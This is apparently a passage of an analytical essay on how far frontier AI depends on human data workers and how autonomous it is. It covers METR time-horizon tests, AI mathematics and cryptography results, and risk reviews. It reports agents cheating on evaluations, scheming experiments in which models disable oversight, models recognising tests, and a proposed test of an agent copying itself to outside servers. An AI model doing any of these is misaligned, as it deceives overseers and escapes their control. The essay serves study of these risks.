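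- Total labor: 1.76 / 1.23 = 1.43, a rise of 43 percent
- Labor relative to development spending: 1.43 / 2.46 = 0.58, a fall of 42 percent
- Labor per unit of capability: 1.43 / 2 = 0.72, a fall of 28 percent

The calculation uses one buyer's budget and another's coding agent to represent the whole industry, and it counts the sellers' profits as labor. The finding that labor spending fell relative to development spending doesn't depend much on the weak figure for Surge's 2025 revenue. For the two sellers to have kept pace with OpenAI's budget, Surge would have needed about $2.7 billion in revenue that year, nearly twice what Moreau reports. The result for capability is much less certain because it depends on the unit used to measure capability. If the unit is a point on an exam, for example, labor per point may well go up as a model's score rises from 90 to 95 percent.

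As developers replace generalists with higher-paid experts, they could also spend more on human labor while buying fewer hours of it. A billion dollars buys about 67 million hours at $15 an hour but only 20 million at $50.

Labor's share may have stopped falling in 2026. Mercor's annualized revenue grew 3.9-fold in the ten months to October. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the annual growth in spending on computing at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, or about 3.2-fold and 2.5-fold over ten months. If the whole human-data industry grew as fast as Mercor, labor's share rose. But Mercor may be taking customers from its rivals. One rival, Scale, lost OpenAI's business in 2025 after Meta, which competes with OpenAI, invested $14.3 billion in Scale.

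Computing still costs far more than human data. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on simulated workplaces and tasks in the following year. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure, so $1 billion a year would be about 2.5 percent of that. The share of training costs was probably higher, because Anthropic spent less on computing earlier in the year and uses some of it to run Claude for customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on computing. The remaining 30 percent also had to cover salaries, so human data must have made up well under 30 percent of its costs.

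For an individual training task, human labor can account for much more of the cost. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, using 500,000 tokens (pieces of text) each time at $15 per million:

500,000 × $15 × 64 / 1,000,000 = $480

If the developer uses the task five times, the computing costs $2,400. A $200 task would then be 8 percent of the combined cost, and a $2,000 task 45 percent. A developer that runs its own models may pay less than $15 per million tokens, which would make the human share larger. Mechanize, which sells such tasks, argues that developers need to spend heavily on both tasks and computing because a bad task wastes the computing spent on it. If that is right, developers will keep buying more human work as they buy more chips.

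### Lasting dependence or new fields

Labor scholars see growing demand as a sign that AI will always depend on people. Antonio Casilli told AFP that as long as generative AI relies on machine learning, developers will need people to check the data for each new model. Companies that sell the data largely agree. According to Contrary Research, Surge was founded on the idea that making AI will require people however research advances. Foody writes that demand for specialized knowledge compounds as models become more capable. Foody and Chen have an obvious interest in saying so, though investors have bet a lot of money that they are right.

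On the other reading, developers pay experts to extend models into fields the models haven't mastered, and the finished models run without those experts. Discarding tasks that models can already solve supports this reading. If a developer throws away accounting problems its model can solve and buys harder ones, task sales rise because the model is improving, not because its old skills need upkeep.

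There is plenty of room for such expansion. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that only 208 of 923 American occupations, including 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations, had a task with at least five test questions in its collection of AI benchmarks. But the map leaves out benchmarks that models have already largely solved, so an occupation can be missing because AI does its tasks well. Mercor also sells benchmarks, so gaps in the map are sales opportunities for the company.

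The more that training in one field carries over to others, the less of this work developers will have to buy for each new field. Surge reported in 2026 that training a model in a simulated customer-support department also improved its results on other tests. But one of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other abilities.

Mercor's forecasts give mixed evidence on whether AI developers will keep depending on human labor. Mercor expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to rise from 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 56 percent in 2030. Direct costs would fall from 67 to 44 percent of revenue, but if revenue doubled, Mercor would still spend about 31 percent more on them. It also expects companies that build general-purpose models to provide less than a third of its revenue by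 2030, with most of the rest coming from AI start-ups and large businesses.

Those new customers could create a more lasting dependence. Foody argues that an agent has to know how a particular company does a task, including the company's systems and policies. Somebody then has to update the agent whenever those policies change, although the company has to tell its human staff about the changes too.

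So labor scholars may well be right that the industry will go on needing people, but its revenue isn't evidence that any finished model needs them. A company that released a new model every month might buy a great deal of human data, and would buy no more if it stopped selling models, even if all its models worked equally well alone.

### What would decide between them

The most useful figure would be how quickly a deployed model loses value once its developer stops adding human data. In 2021 Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues at DeepMind came close to measuring this when they found that language models trained on text up to a certain date predicted newer text less and less well. Their result doesn't isolate the contribution of paid data workers, because the models lacked all new text, most of which people write for reasons other than training AI.

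A developer could isolate it by training two versions of a model with the same computing budget and the same recent text, giving only one of them the latest expert tasks, and then testing both every month on new work from real customers. If the version without expert tasks fell further behind each month on jobs it had once done well, that would support the labor scholars' reading. If it fell behind only in new fields, the experts' work was expanding what the model could do. The test should measure completed work rather than price, because a model that hasn't become any worse can still lose most of its market value when a rival releases a better one.

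Developers' purchasing records would also help show what this labor is for. If developers still buy as many bookkeeping tasks years after their models have mastered bookkeeping, then evidently the skill needs upkeep or customers keep demanding higher standards. If purchases in each field rise and then fall sharply, people are mostly teaching models new skills.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and hadn't resumed it by late July. If Meta's AI products had needed Mercor's contractors to answer users, the products would have failed within hours. The suspension doesn't show how well the products would work after years without new human data, because Meta had other suppliers.

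Some developers have begun publishing figures about how they build AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of the research AI does itself, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic could also report how many hours of human work it buys, and how many of those hours are spent on skills its models already have.

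## Tests of AI systems working without human help

Tests of operational autonomy can show how well a finished model works alone, which sales of human data can't. Testers give a system a task and some tools, let it work without human help, and score the result.

METR, the group where Ajeya Cotra works, runs the best-known tests of this kind. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

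1. Engineers turn the model into an agent and fix faults in the setup using a few practice tasks.
2. The agent receives written instructions for a task, usually in software, machine learning or computer security.
3. It works alone until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it can produce.
4. Software scores the result.
5. METR runs each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.

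The whole process usually takes METR's staff at least a week or two, but nobody helps the agent during step 3.

### Reading a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure that METR reports, the 50 percent time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. One way to write such a curve is

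*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>),

where *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

In a January update, METR (2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, meaning it should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person 5 hours and 20 minutes. If *b* were 1, the model would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of 1 hour 20 minutes and 33 percent of the time on tasks of 10 hours 40 minutes. The confidence interval for the time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes, or from just under 3 hours to just over 12.

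The 320 minutes measure how hard the tasks are, not how long Claude worked. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. The model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR has struggled to find tasks hard enough for newer models. In January it had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it added much longer tasks and published its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that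 models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year.

The choice of tasks affects these figures. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes in January, mostly because METR had revised its tasks. Cheating can also inflate the scores. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs that had counted as successes.

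### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are tidier than ordinary work. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when their work is scored on overall quality instead of by an automatic check. The people METR times are also new to each project, so an employee who knew the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

The November tests included work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra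 at real work?*

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports internal figures that OpenAI has published. The company's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. They succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that such figures discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. Using scores on other benchmarks, he estimated that the best models in September had an 80 percent time horizon of 26.7 hours. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI, which would be about 12 minutes. The gap is too big to ignore, even though his 26.7 hours is an extrapolation and some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection he discusses.

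A 12-minute horizon at 80 percent reliability can be consistent with 46 percent success on tasks of two to four hours if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Agents would then also fail fairly often on short tasks, so a company would have to check even small jobs. It would still depend on people, but they would be its own researchers rather than the annotators who helped train the model.

### Mathematics and cryptography

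On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. For most of the problems, then, nobody gave the model hints or corrected its mistakes while it worked.

People still chose the problems, and the model made progress on only about 9 percent of them, so a person or a program had to separate the good results from the rest. Software can do part of this sorting. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. For those papers, a person only has to confirm that the code states the right problem. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because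 of a sign error.

An earlier release shows that human work can come after a model has solved a problem. In August, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results whose solutions would have cost about $2,000 in computing at its public prices. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts.

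Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives a more detailed account of two attacks by its Claude Mythos Preview model. The first was on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. Claude found a symmetry in the lattice, or regular grid of points, on which HAWK depends. Experts had missed it in two years of review. For the smallest version of HAWK, the discovery reduced the expected amount of computation needed to recover a secret key from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million.

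One researcher worked with several copies of Claude for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mainly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. One copy of Claude dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another made it work, providing a second opinion that might otherwise have come from a human colleague.

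The second attack was on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, weakened from the usual 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. Claude made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster, though the attack is still completely impractical. At first, Claude kept concluding that no improvement was possible. A researcher told it that models give up too easily on such problems, then suggested the seven-round version. Over the next three days, the researcher sent three further substantive messages, telling Claude to stop looking for simple attacks, telling it not to switch to a different cipher, and finally asking again for "proper research".

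None of these messages contained any cryptography, so the discovery was Claude's. But Anthropic goes too far when it says in its summary that Claude found the attack "fully autonomously". Without the messages, Claude might have stopped or chosen an easier target, which a test like METR's would have recorded as a failure. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to verify because they could run it.

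### AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, so Claude did not do it alone. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and those ratings may be too favorable to the models.

METR had unusually broad access to Anthropic in autumn 2026 and, according to Newsroom America, concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

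In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still direct this work, set the research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

| Case | Before the work | During the work | Afterwards |
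|---|---|---|---|
| October mathematics | People chose about 4,000 problems and wrote prompts | Mostly no help | People released the manuscripts and withdrew three |
| HAWK | People chose the target and built the workspace | One researcher gave occasional nontechnical advice | People consulted academics, told HAWK's designers and published |
| Seven-round AES | People built the tools and chose the cipher | A researcher sent short messages urging Claude on | People spent several hundred hours checking the attack and preparing the paper |
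| OpenAI's research agents | People set priorities and defined tasks | Researchers directed the work | People judged results and decided what to deploy |

Much of this human work is a safeguard or a matter of taste, and a company could drop some of it by accepting more mistakes. Checking is harder to drop, and Anthropic expects it to become the bottleneck as models produce results faster than researchers can verify them. The research as a whole would then depend more on people, even as they contributed less to each discovery.

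### What the Yang–Mills proof owed to people

On October 26 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The proof shows that the pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues also said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the earlier human work behind the proof hadn't received proper credit.

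This is a serious complaint about scholarship, and it is close to Lilly Irani's concern with who counts as the author of a result, but it isn't evidence that anyone helped the model while it worked. A doctoral student who builds on a published theorem without citing it has treated its author badly, but may still have written the thesis alone.

It would be evidence against the model's independence if, for instance, the prompts showed that a physicist had told it which approach to try after it got stuck. The committee's complaint about credit doesn't bear on the model's independence, because it would be just as valid if the prompts showed no such help.

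### Whether people stage the tests

People write the prompts and design the situations used to test AI, so a critic can argue that the results are staged. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) make a careful version of this argument in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare experiments on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They criticize both fields for attributing human traits too readily, relying on anecdotes and lacking a clear theory.

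The most famous of those apes was a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. His trainer, the psychologist Herbert Terrace, studied videotapes and found that Nim mostly signed after his teachers prompted him, and often repeated their signs. Similarly, when researchers tell a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then let it discover that someone plans to stop it, they prompt most of what it does next.

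One reply is that researchers can change the instructions and see whether the behavior changes. Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, did this in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). When Meinke and colleagues gave models a goal without strongly urging them to pursue it, some still schemed, but only rarely. So the urging accounted for much of the behavior, but not all of it.

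Another reply is that an artificial situation can produce a real response, as a fire drill does. A staged experiment can show that a model will disable an oversight mechanism in certain conditions, though not how often those conditions arise. Even rare conditions deserve attention, because with enough users, some will give a model reckless instructions.

Staging can also make a model look safer than it is, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would otherwise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

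The objection is much weaker against tests of ability. A researcher can prompt a model to act like a villain, but can't give it the ability to break a signature scheme by telling it to try harder. A prompt could contain a hint, but this is less likely with HAWK because the researcher wasn't a lattice expert. Success is also clear from whether the attack recovers the key, whereas Nim's teachers had to interpret his signs.

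In *主張：「超知能」近づく？* (MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition), Gebru and Bender (2026) object to how companies present such results. They argue that talk of "rogue" models shifts blame from the company to the product, and that poor security explains the hacking incidents reported that summer. But a company can be to blame for a break-in that its agent carried out alone. They also say the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they looked, but they wrote this before OpenAI's October release.

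### Why METR judged the risk to be low

In its August report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk, as of July, of causing a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on behalf of METR, but only as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

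Anthropic's argument about misalignment doesn't appear to consider dependence on data workers. Its eight main claims cover hidden abilities, harmful tendencies, protective measures and deliberate tampering, and none of their headings mentions data workers. This omission is reasonable because annotators can't stop a finished model by quitting.

Data work could still matter indirectly. Records of who handled the training data might help rule out tampering. Expert-written tasks also affect how capable the next model will be, so a shortage of experts could keep capabilities limited for longer, though it wouldn't make the models Anthropic already had any less capable.

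The staff who oversee Claude while it works, for example by reviewing its changes to code, matter more to Anthropic's argument. METR didn't attribute the low risk mainly to such safeguards. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A risk judgment that depends on a model's limited capability has to be revisited with each new model. METR (2025) had already relied partly on limited capability when reviewing Claude Opus 4. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to METR (2026), a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was a substantial step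 above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

Labor scholars could contribute to such reviews by identifying where a model would need live human help to cause harm. They might argue, for example, that an agent trying to copy itself to another company's servers would get stuck unless someone there approved a payment. METR could then give an agent that task in a closed test environment, with nobody to approve the payment, and see whether it found another way.
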